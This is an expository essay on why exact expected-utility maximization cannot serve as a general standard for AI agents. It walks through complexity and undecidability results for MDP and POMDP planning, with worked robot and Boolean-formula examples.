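# Why exact expected-utility maximization cannot be the standard for AI agents: the complexity and uncomputability results

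## Trying as exact maximization, and how difficulty is measured

Expected-utility maximization is the textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each option, an agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest sum. Economists and decision theorists treat the rule as a standard of rational choice, and AI researchers have long used it to specify what an agent should do. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as the people they serve would want, the rule is also the simplest way to express "this system is trying to do what I want" mathematically. But computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can follow the rule in every case, however long it runs. They have also shown that following it would take impossibly long, given assumptions that most specialists accept but nobody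 has proved.

The word "trying" comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. The assistant may misread an instruction, overlook a bad side effect or be wrong about H's tastes and still count as aligned, because he intends the term to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. If A goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, A is still trying to do what H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano uses philosophers' terms to call this definition *de dicto* (A aims at "whatever H wants") rather than *de re* (A aims at the particular thing that H in fact wants).

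Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise and hopes that a sharper concept lies behind it, but he offers no formula. He warns against equating a system's motives with the objective its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximize it. A formal reading is better based on the agent's choices and beliefs.

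The simplest reading of that kind needs two terms. The principal is the person or group whose utility the agent is meant to serve. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions. On this reading, an agent is trying to do what its principal wants if it follows a policy π* such that

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{h} U(h)\,\Pr(h \mid \pi)$$

Here h ranges over all possible complete histories, U(h) is the principal's utility for h, and Pr(h | π) is the probability the agent assigns to h, supposing that it follows π. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the same standard sum to define the expected value of a policy, but with the agent's own value function in place of the principal's utility. Exact maximization means choosing, in every situation, an act or policy whose expected utility no alternative exceeds.

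The expected-utility formula handles the apples example well if the agent treats the principal's taste as one more unknown fact about the world. An agent that is 80 percent sure the principal wants apples maximizes expected utility by buying them, even if the principal turns out to want something else. The agent can also ask first, which is worthwhile when asking is less trouble than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. This fits Christiano's remark that an aligned AI would weigh how much a decision matters to H against how annoying it would be to ask.

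So the formula forgives false beliefs. It does not forgive bad calculation. An agent with accurate beliefs and, on any ordinary view, good will can still miss the best policy among billions, and by the formula it was then not trying. Christiano's definition leaves ability out altogether. The formula separates motive from knowledge but not from computing power, and the complexity theorems matter to alignment because of that gap. (One later repair, bounded optimality, compares the agent only with other programs that its own machine could run.)

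### One decision, with numbers

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate planning with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. Cut the case down to a single choice. The mailbox was empty a moment ago and mail arrives with probability 0.2 per step, so the robot gives probability 0.2 to there being mail now. It can collect or stay. Suppose the principal's utility is 10 for collecting mail that is there, −3 for a wasted trip, and 0 for staying in either case. Then:

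- collect: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−3) = −0.4
- stay: 0

The robot should stay. The same paper describes a noisy sensor that reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is mail and 0.05 when there is none. If the robot uses this sensor and it reports mail, Bayes' rule raises the probability of mail from 0.2 to 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.040), or about 0.82, and collecting is then worth about 7.7. If it reports no mail, the probability drops to about 0.02 and collecting is worth about −2.7.

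With two possible readings and two actions, there are four policies. Always staying has an expected utility of 0, and always collecting has −0.4. Collecting only after a report of no mail has −2.12. Collecting only after a report of mail has 1.72, the highest of the four, so an exact maximizer chooses that policy.

Even in this toy example, the robot has three separate tasks: updating its beliefs on the reading, evaluating the outcomes by the principal's utility, and searching for the best policy. All three are trivial here, but each can become hard even when the other two stay easy. The growth of the search is the easiest to see. If the robot takes a reading before each of three decisions, there are 14 points at which it might have to choose and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. With five decisions there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion. A large number of policies does not prove that finding the best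 one is hard, because a clever method may skip nearly all of them. Determining whether the search is hard requires a model of sequential choice and a way to measure difficulty.

### States, signals and horizons

The basic model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each transition between states under each action, and rewards. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state before it acts. For the robot, a state might record which of five places it is in, whether mail is waiting, and whether it is carrying mail, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states.

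The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, and changing it can change which action is best. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, mail is waiting, the user has asked for coffee, and the robot holds neither. Each step without an open coffee request earns 3, and each step without undelivered mail earns 1. Handing over mail always works, but handing over coffee works 30 percent of the time. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, which has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the coffee. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, which has an expected reward of 2.43, compared with 2 for the mail, because there is time for a second attempt at the handover.

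With an infinite horizon, many policies may have infinite total reward, so total reward can't rank them. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The same formula gives the expected undiscounted reward of a robot that breaks down with probability 1 − γ at every step.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state. It gets only signals whose probabilities depend on the state, as with the mail sensor, so its policy has to work from the history of signals and actions. The agent can summarize that history in a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. For the mailbox alone, the belief state is one number, the probability that mail is waiting. It is 0.02 after a report of no mail, 0.22 one step later, since new mail may have come, and 0.37 after another step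 without a check. The agent can plan as well from its belief state as from the full history, so a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are probability distributions.

### Problems, instances and classes

In complexity theory, a problem is a whole class of questions that one algorithm must answer, and an instance is one question in that class. For example, finding the best policy for any given POMDP and horizon is a problem, and deciding what a particular robot should do, given particular probabilities, is one instance of it. A problem is tractable if a single algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the running time never exceeds some fixed power of the input size. Because this definition includes the worst case, one family of hard instances is enough to make a problem intractable, even if the rest are easy.

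Solving one huge instance therefore shows little about how hard the problem is in general. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Proving that no shorter tour exists took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor. The proof covers only that instance, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every instance.

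The standard complexity classes contain yes-or-no questions, so theorists restate "find the best policy" as "is there a policy with expected utility of at least k?" Questions about Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with *and*, *or* and *not*, give a natural example for each class.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some algorithm answers every instance in polynomial time | Does this assignment of values make the formula true? |
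| NP | Every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does any assignment make it true? |
| PP | The answer is yes when more than half of the candidates pass a polynomial-time check | Do more than half of the assignments make it true? |
| PSPACE | Some algorithm answers every instance in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Two players set the variables in turn: can the first force the formula to come out true? |

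Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE contains PP, for instance, because a machine can run through the assignments one at a time, reuse the same memory for each, and keep a count.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction, which is a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group. Swapping friends and strangers throughout the network turns any 300 mutual friends into 300 mutual strangers. A fast program for finding strangers would therefore find friends too, so the strangers problem is at least as hard as the friends problem. To show that a new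 problem is hard, theorists translate a known hard problem into it, rather than the reverse.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The friends problem, the yes-or-no version of the traveling salesman problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for them all. The class PP suits expected utility because an expectation is a weighted count over possible histories. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that merely calculating the expected reward of a given small policy over a finite run of a POMDP, without searching for a better one, is PP-complete.

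### What is proved and what is only believed

Computer scientists have proved less than this vocabulary suggests. Nobody has shown that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he believed P and NP differ but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because a proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

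Claims announced in the autumn of 2026 would not settle whether P equals NP, even if they all hold up. According to Eurasia Review, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms in October for 3-SAT, a restricted version of the "does any assignment make it true?" question. These algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption, stronger than P ≠ NP, about how fast worst-case running time grows. Researchers were still examining how the 3-SAT results fit together. In November both companies also claimed to have separated VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. But an algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be slower than every polynomial, and the algebraic classes concern a different task.

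P is known to be strictly smaller than EXPTIME, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. PSPACE contains P and is contained in EXPTIME, so it must differ from at least one of them, but nobody knows which.

Undecidability is also certain. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. The classic case is the halting problem: given a program and its input, will the program ever stop? Suppose some algorithm D always answered correctly. One could then write a program that runs D on the program's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts, looping forever if D's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". D is wrong about that program, so D cannot exist. Faster hardware makes no difference, nor would a proof that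 P = NP. (Some undecidable quantities are still limit computable: an algorithm's successive guesses converge on the right value without any signal that they have arrived.)

All of these results concern the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues note that the planning results show how badly any algorithm can do on an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance, and that a builder will be more interested in the instances that come up in practice. Fortnow likewise grants that even if P ≠ NP, programs could work well on the cases of NP problems that people care about. A hardness theorem therefore doesn't show that a given robot in a given office cannot find its best policy. But exact maximization, as a general standard for trying, covers every situation an agent might face, so worst-case results count against it.

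### Planning when the agent sees everything

Sequential choice under uncertainty is not hard in itself. The 20-state robot has five actions (move either way, stay, pick up mail, deliver mail), and so 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies that assign one action to each state. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe how to find the best one without searching through them. Give each state s an unknown v(s), the best total discounted reward obtainable from there. Then, writing their method for rewards where they use costs, minimize the sum of all the v(s) subject to

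$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for every state s and action a. Each inequality states that a state is worth at least as much as taking some action there and doing as well as possible afterwards. The smallest numbers that satisfy all of them are the optimal values, and the best action in each state is one for which the inequality is tight. This is a linear program with 20 unknowns and 100 constraints, and algorithms exist that solve linear programs in time polynomial in the numbers of unknowns and constraints and in the number of bits needed to write down the coefficients.

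A slow algorithm can make the same problem look harder than it is. One natural method starts from any policy and repeatedly improves it at the first state where an improvement is possible. Littman and colleagues describe a family of MDPs on which this method steps through 2^(N/2−2) policies, where N is the number of states, even though the starting policy differs from the optimal one at a single state. For 60 states, that is about 268 million policies. The problem is still in P because another algorithm solves it in polynomial time, whereas a hardness theorem applies to every algorithm.

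*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the fully observed problem is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with rewards averaged over time. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, but splitting the work across many processors probably wouldn't speed it up greatly.

*Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* names two additions that prevent the optimal policy from being computed in polynomial time: incomplete information about the state, and a very succinct description of the system. The second matters because "polynomial" above meant polynomial in the number of states. The full office robot of Boutilier and colleagues, with coffee requests and a lab to tidy, has only six features but 400 states. Thirty more yes-or-no features would take it past 400 billion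 states, and the linear program has one unknown for each state. Incomplete information makes the program even larger. Once the robot has to rely on its noisy sensor, the program needs an unknown for every belief state, and even for a single mailbox there is one for every probability from 0 to 1.

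## Planning with hidden information and a fixed deadline

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* gives strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can efficiently solve every planning problem with hidden information and a fixed deadline. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the following problem is PSPACE-complete: given a POMDP with its probabilities and rewards laid out in tables, a horizon shorter than the number of states, and a threshold k, decide whether some policy that can use the whole history has an expected total reward of at least k. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP and PP. The infinite number of possible belief states doesn't by itself make planning hard, because a run of fixed length can reach only finitely many of them, and an algorithm might need to examine only a few.

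Showing that the question belongs to PSPACE is the easier half of the proof. An algorithm can walk through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, keeping in memory only the current branch and its running totals. This may take exponentially long, but it needs little memory because the horizon is short. The harder half is a translation of quantified Boolean formulas into planning problems.

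### A formula as a planning problem

Consider the formula

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\ (x \lor y) \land (\lnot y \lor z) \land (y \lor \lnot z)$$

It asserts that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, some value of z makes all three clauses true. The assertion is correct. Setting x to true takes care of the first clause, and copying y's value into z takes care of the other two. The corresponding planning problem runs as follows:

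1. A random draw selects one of the three clauses, each with probability 1/3. The agent doesn't see which.
2. The agent sets x.
3. A fair coin sets y, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent sets z.
5. The agent pays a cost of 1 if the selected clause is false, and nothing if it is true.

The agent has two choices for x and four rules for setting z in response to y, so there are eight policies. Their expected costs are:

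| Rule for z | x true | x false |
|---|---|---|
| Copy y | 0 | 1/6 |
| Always true | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always false | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Opposite of y | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For example, an agent that sets both x and z to true incurs a penalty only when the coin makes y false and the draw has selected the third clause, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3.

The expected cost is zero only if no combination of coin result and clause leads to a cost. A zero-cost policy therefore sets x and z so that every clause is true however the coin falls, and such a policy exists exactly when the quantified formula is true. If the agent had to set z before seeing y, the quantifier order would be ∃x ∃z ∀y, the formula would be false, and the lowest possible expected cost would be 1/6.

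The difficulty comes from hiding the clause, which forces the agent to satisfy every clause with a single plan. If the agent knew the clause, it would need to satisfy only that one, and could avoid all cost even when the formula as a whole is false. It would then face an ordinary MDP, which it could solve quickly by working backwards from the last step.

The translation is also compact, as a reduction requires. A state needs to record only the selected clause, the next variable, the value just set, and whether the clause is true yet. For n variables and m clauses, 4m(n + 1) states and a starting state are enough. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is about 160,000 states. But the agent may need to remember earlier values that the state leaves out. If coins set half of the variables, the agent's last choice may have to depend on 50 coin results, which have about 1.1 quadrillion possible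 combinations.

The problem is easier without observations. A policy is then a list of actions, one for each step, and calculating its expected reward takes polynomial time. The list therefore serves as the short certificate that NP requires, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is NP-complete. Observations allow better policies but make them too long to serve as certificates.

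### How policies multiply

To write out a policy for n decisions with c possible observations before each, one needs c + c² + … + cⁿ entries, by the count of Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. With two observations and two actions, as for the robot at the mailbox, the numbers grow like this:

| Decisions | Entries in one policy | Number of policies |
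|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 10⁶¹⁶ |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | a number of about 631,000 digits |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | a number of about 646 million digits |

A planner can avoid trying every policy by starting with the final decision, finding the best action for each possible history, and working backwards. For O observations, A actions and horizon H, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives the running time of this method as roughly (OA)^H steps. The robot would need about a million steps for 10 decisions and about a trillion for 20. This is far less than the number of policies, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

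Another method plans over a grid of belief states instead of histories. Its running time grows only moderately with the horizon, but exponentially with the number of hidden states, because each state adds a dimension to the grid. Researchers call this problem the curse of dimensionality, and they call the exponential growth of histories with the horizon the curse of history. A planner can choose which of the two to face, but the PSPACE result makes it unlikely that any method avoids both on every instance.

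### Doing the work in advance

A developer could spend months computing a good policy and then deploy an agent that only has to look up or quickly calculate its next action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited precomputation, an agent limited to polynomial time and memory during the run cannot in general carry out an optimal policy, unless PSPACE equals the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ.

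Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a short string u such that, for every short string v, a polynomial-time check of u and v succeeds?" A quantified formula can switch between "there is" and "for every" many more times, up to once per variable. Most complexity theorists believe that the extra switches let such formulas express problems outside Σ₂ᵖ, but, as with P ≠ NP, nobody has proved it.

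If precomputation always produced a short description d from which a fast program could work out the optimal action after any history, we could restate the truth of any quantified formula as a question about d. Is there a d such that, for every sequence of coin results and every clause, the actions computed from d make the clause true? Checking one sequence and one clause takes polynomial time, so this question is in Σ₂ᵖ, and all of PSPACE would be too, contrary to the assumption. The argument depends only on the length of d and the speed of the program, not on how long it took to find d.

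A trained neural network fits this description. Training is the precomputation, the network's weights are d, and running the network is the fast program. If PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ differ, for some families of planning problems no networks of polynomial size and running time choose optimally after every history. More training would not help, because no such weights exist. However, the theorem concerns families of ever larger problems, so a complete table of best actions for a single small problem may still fit in memory.

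Golowich and colleagues extend the result to policies within a fixed margin of the best, and to descriptions somewhat longer than polynomial. They assume that the exponential hierarchy, a series of complexity classes defined like Σ₂ᵖ but with exponential time, does not collapse to its second level. Because a near-optimal policy may fail on some sequences of coin results, their proof simulates many runs of the policy that d describes and averages the rewards, instead of checking every sequence.

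A developer could instead ask only for the best policy of a limited size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that this problem is complete for NP^PP, which is NP with a PP question in place of the polynomial-time check and is, as far as anyone knows, a lower class than PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues mention a well-known test maze in which an agent with one bit of memory can act optimally. In other problems, the best small policy can be much worse than the best policy overall, so limiting the size changes the standard as well as the difficulty of meeting it.

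### Settling for nearly the best

The formula construction doesn't rule out a fast planner that always gets close to the optimum. When a formula is false, every policy has some chance of incurring a penalty, but that chance can be as small as the probability of drawing one particular coin sequence and one particular clause, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 50 coins and 400 clauses. A planner accurate to within 0.01 could not distinguish this from zero.

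Lusena and colleagues rule it out, on the usual assumptions, by widening the gap. Their method is simplest for an agent that observes nothing. Such an agent sets all the variables of an ordinary formula with m clauses, and a hidden draw again selects the clause that counts. They chain m² rounds of this game together and pay a reward of 1 only if the agent gets through them all. If some assignment makes the formula true, the agent can repeat it and always collect the reward. If none does, the agent fails each round with probability at least 1/m, and its chance of getting through is at most

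$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \le e^{-m}$$

For ten clauses, that means 100 rounds and a chance of about 0.00003. A planner that guaranteed even 1 percent of the best possible reward would have to reach at least 0.01 whenever the formula can be made true, so we could use its performance to tell whether the formula can be made true. Such a planner can run in polynomial time only if P = NP.

For an agent that does observe and remember, a polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the best expected reward to within a fraction ε, for any fixed ε from 0 up to but not including 1, if and only if P = PSPACE. The proof uses a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir to convert any PSPACE question into a game against coin flips that the agent can win almost always if the answer is yes and almost never if it is no. This result is about calculating the value of the best policy. Writing out the policy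 itself, entry by entry, would take exponential time even if P = PSPACE.

Guaranteeing a margin of error in points rather than percentages is also hard. Suppose an algorithm always came within 5 points of the optimum. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, running the algorithm, and dividing its answer by 1,000 would leave an error of at most 0.005. If rewards have no upper limit, a larger multiplier can make the error as small as desired. Limiting each reward to between 0 and 1 prevents this rescaling, but Golowich and colleagues report that finding the optimal value to within a constant margin is still PSPACE-hard.

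Even matching the average policy can be intractable. Lusena and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the latest observation, and show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find one at least as good as the average of all such policies only if P = NP. In their construction, a policy scores 1 if it makes a given logical formula true and 0 otherwise. If one policy in a trillion scores 1, the average is a trillionth, so any policy that reaches the average must score 1 and make the formula true.

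Lusena and colleagues expect existing algorithms to be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but no general algorithm can guarantee both on every instance unless these classes collapse. They conclude that testing planners on real problems may be the best available way to judge them. Such tests don't provide a formal standard that holds in every situation.

### Compact descriptions and several agents

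So far, the size of an instance has included a table entry for every state. If a designer describes the system by its features instead, a planner that takes polynomial time in the number of states may take exponential time in the length of the description.

How much this matters depends on the kind of policy, the horizon and what the agent sees. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997), an early version of *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, classifies the combinations. Their complexity ranges from nondeterministic logarithmic space, which lies inside P, to exponential space, which is strictly larger than PSPACE. Even when the agent sees everything, if the system is described compactly, deciding whether the agent can reach a goal with a given probability is PSPACE-complete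 for plans with polynomially many steps and EXPTIME-complete without that limit. Lusena and colleagues add that for such systems, even coming within a constant margin of the best reward is EXPTIME-hard. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Splitting the information between agents has a similar effect. Suppose one office robot sees the mailboxes and another sees the coffee requests, and together they know the full state. A central planner with both views would face an ordinary MDP. If each robot must act on its own observations alone, the problem becomes a decentralized MDP, or a decentralized POMDP if even their combined observations leave the state uncertain. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that both problems are NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number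 of states. In NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, a yes answer has a certificate of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Because P is strictly smaller than NEXP, neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

The proof uses a puzzle in which one must decide whether an n × n board can be covered with given types of tile, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. A few binary digits are enough to specify the size of a 1,024 × 1,024 board, but a solution has to fill more than a million squares. In the planning problem, each of two agents learns the coordinates of one square, bit by bit, without learning the other's square, and then names a tile type for its own. The agents lose reward if they name different types for the same square, or if their squares are adjacent and the rules don't allow those types side by side.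 They can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both follow the same legal tiling, agreed on beforehand, so finding a plan that never loses reward means solving the puzzle.

Storing both sets of coordinates in the state would make the state space exponentially large. Instead, the agents have to repeat their coordinates after naming the tiles, and the system checks each agent on one secretly chosen bit. As with the hidden clause, an agent that doesn't know which bit will be checked has to get them all right.

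Communication between agents can remove the difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues cite a tractable algorithm for agents that share all their information at every step, even if the information arrives one step late. If the agents share it only every K steps, the number of states in a known planning method grows doubly exponentially with K.

### When observations are informative enough

In the formula game, nothing the agent sees gives any hint about the selected clause. Real sensors are usually more helpful, and Golowich and colleagues ask how much information is enough to make planning easier. Let b and b′ be any two belief states, and let M be the table of observation probabilities for each state. Their condition, γ-observability, requires at every step that

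$$\lVert M^{\top}b - M^{\top}b' \rVert_1 \ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

for some γ > 0. The right side measures how far apart the two beliefs are, by summing the differences in the probabilities they give to each state. The left side does the same for the observations they predict. Beliefs that differ substantially must therefore predict noticeably different observations. The robot's mail sensor meets the condition with γ = 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, the difference between its chances of reporting mail when there is some and when there is none.

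Under this condition, old information loses its value quickly. Two agents that start with different beliefs but see the same observations will, on average, come to agree, and the expected difference between them shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A planner can therefore ignore all but a short window of recent actions and observations. For S states, Golowich and colleagues obtain a policy within ε of the best in time

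$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

where C is a constant. The running time is quasipolynomial: the exponent isn't fixed, as it would be for a polynomial, but it grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. As a rough comparison, for n = 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The condition places no limits on how states change, which helps when a designer can improve the sensors but not the world. But each observation has to be informative by itself, so a sensor that reveals the state only over several steps doesn't qualify. There must also be at least as many possible observations as states, so the 400-state office robot would need at least 400 distinct readings.

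It also isn't enough for every pair of states to look different. Suppose the robot needs to know whether mail is waiting and whether someone wants coffee, and at each step its sensor picks one of these facts at random and reports it correctly. Any two of the four states give different probabilities of reports. But a robot evenly split between "both" and "neither" expects the same reports as one evenly split between "only mail" and "only coffee". In both cases, each of the four possible reports has probability 1/4, so γ is 0. Golowich and colleagues prove that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the weaker, pairwise condition doesn't allow quasipolynomial planning in general.

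This particular sensor does satisfy a newer condition. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, published in November, call a POMDP ρ-decodable if, at every step, some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone succeeds with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In symbols, a guessing rule D must satisfy

$$\sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid s)\, D(s \mid y)\ \ge\ \rho \quad \text{for every state } s$$

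where y ranges over the observations. When the robot's sensor reports that mail is waiting, the robot can toss a coin to guess whether someone wants coffee. It will be right half the time in every state, so ρ = 1/2.

If the robot knew that a guess was right, it could discard everything that happened earlier. It never knows, but over a long enough stretch at least one guess is very likely to have been right. The planner therefore keeps a window of recent actions, observations and guesses, along with a probability distribution over how long ago the state was last revealed. The window needs about

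$$L = \frac{2}{\rho}\,\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. For ρ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, that is 52 steps when the horizon is 100, and only 89 when it is 10,000. The planning time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ. That doesn't make the method practical. With two actions, four observations and four states, the proof allows for up to 32⁵², or about 10⁷⁸, different windows of 52 steps, and for so few states a grid over beliefs would be far cheaper.

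Dobson and colleagues show that every γ-observable POMDP is also decodable, with ρ at least γ²/9, so their condition covers more cases. It is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. They disclose that OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case, which they generalized and simplified.

With S states and O observations, the decodability parameter ρ can't exceed O/S, because the guessing rule's success probabilities over all the states add up to at most O. A robot with 400 states and two readings has a ρ of at most 1/200, so the exponent in the running time is at least 200 times as large as for ρ = 1. In the formula game with m clauses, ρ is at most 1/m, so it shrinks as the formulas grow and the quasipolynomial bound no longer applies.

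Even under these conditions, planning probably can't be done in polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues construct observable POMDPs in which planning requires quasipolynomial time, and Dobson and colleagues point out that the same examples are decodable. But this lower bound and the one for the pairwise condition both assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 are correct, they refute that hypothesis, and neither lower bound is established. The planning algorithms and the PSPACE results would still hold.

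These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that is unsure what its principal wants. In the apples example, the principal's taste is part of the hidden state. If a step gives no signal about taste, two beliefs that differ only about taste predict the same observations, and γ is 0. Decodability still holds, but ρ can be no larger than one divided by the number of possible tastes. That is tolerable for apples and oranges, but if the principal has 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, there are about a million possibilities and ρ is at most about one in a million. Failing the condition doesn't prove that a problem is hard. A grid over beliefs works well when the hidden taste never changes, has only a few possible values and is the only thing the agent can't see. With a million possible tastes, that grid would have about a million dimensions.

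## Planning with hidden information and no deadline

With a fixed deadline, an agent can always find an exactly optimal policy by working through every possible history. This search is finite, though it may take longer than the age of the universe. Many tasks have no fixed deadline. A robot meant to run forever has an infinite horizon. A robot told to find a lost parcel, however long that takes, has an indefinite horizon, because the task ends when it finds the parcel but the number of steps has no limit known in advance.

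Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003, the journal version of work first presented in 1999) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that planning with hidden state and no deadline is undecidable. Given a POMDP and a threshold k, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy has an expected utility above k. The theorem covers total reward, with or without discounting, and average reward per step. It holds even for an agent that observes nothing.

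### From plans to strings

Without observations, a policy is a list of actions. Suppose the office robot's mail sensor is broken. The mailbox starts empty, mail arrives with probability 0.2 per step and then stays, and the robot can make only one trip. If it waits n steps before going, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This probability is 0.2 after one step, 0.36 after two, and just over 0.99 after 21.

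This planning problem is also a probabilistic finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols one at a time. Each symbol changes the machine's state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The translation works piece by piece:

1. Each hidden state of the world becomes a state of the automaton. Here these are "empty", "mail waiting", "success" and "failure".
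2. Each action becomes a symbol, say W for waiting and C for collecting.
3. The probabilities with which an action changes the world become the probabilities with which its symbol changes the automaton.
4. The goal, "success", becomes the accepting state.

A plan is now a string, such as WWC, and its chance of success is the probability that the automaton accepts it, which is 0.36 for WWC. The translation also works in reverse, so any question about these automata is also a question about planning without observations.

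The string-existence problem, also called the emptiness problem, asks whether an automaton accepts any string with probability above a threshold λ. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, writes it as the question whether there are symbols σ₁, …, σₘ such that

$$\pi^{\top} M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2} \cdots M_{\sigma_m} f > \lambda$$

Here π lists the starting probabilities of the states, M_σ is the table of transition probabilities for the symbol σ, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state.

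Calculating the left side for any one string is easy, so a program could go through all strings in order of length and stop at the first whose value exceeds λ. The program will find such a string if there is one and otherwise run forever, so a user who has waited through a billion strings still can't tell whether one exists. For the mailbox, the formula 1 − 0.8ⁿ answers this question immediately, but the theorem shows that no method can answer it for every automaton.

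The mailbox example also has no best policy, even for a robot with unlimited computing power. Waiting one more step always improves the robot's chances, but waiting forever guarantees failure, so every policy has a better alternative and exact maximization is impossible. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, use an example of the same form to distinguish problems in which some policy succeeds with probability 1 from those in which policies can get as close to 1 as desired but never reach it. With a deadline or discounting, and finitely many actions, a best policy always exists.

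### How a plan can encode a computation

Rote works through a proof that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989 and that Madani and colleagues later published in detail. The proof uses counter machines to translate the halting problem into string existence. A two-counter machine has a fixed set of internal states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it checks which counters are at zero. Depending on the result and its current state, it can raise or lower each counter by 1, and it moves to a new state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can do anything a computer program can, so no algorithm can always determine whether they halt.

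For any such machine, one can design a world in which the agent's actions spell out a record of a run, from the start to the halting state. A counter value of 10 takes ten actions to write. The world's hidden state can track whether the record has the right format, begins with both counters at zero, follows the machine's rules from one internal state to the next, and finishes in the halting state. But counter values can grow without limit, so a world with finitely many states can't store them all and therefore can't check directly that the agent has carried each value over correctly.

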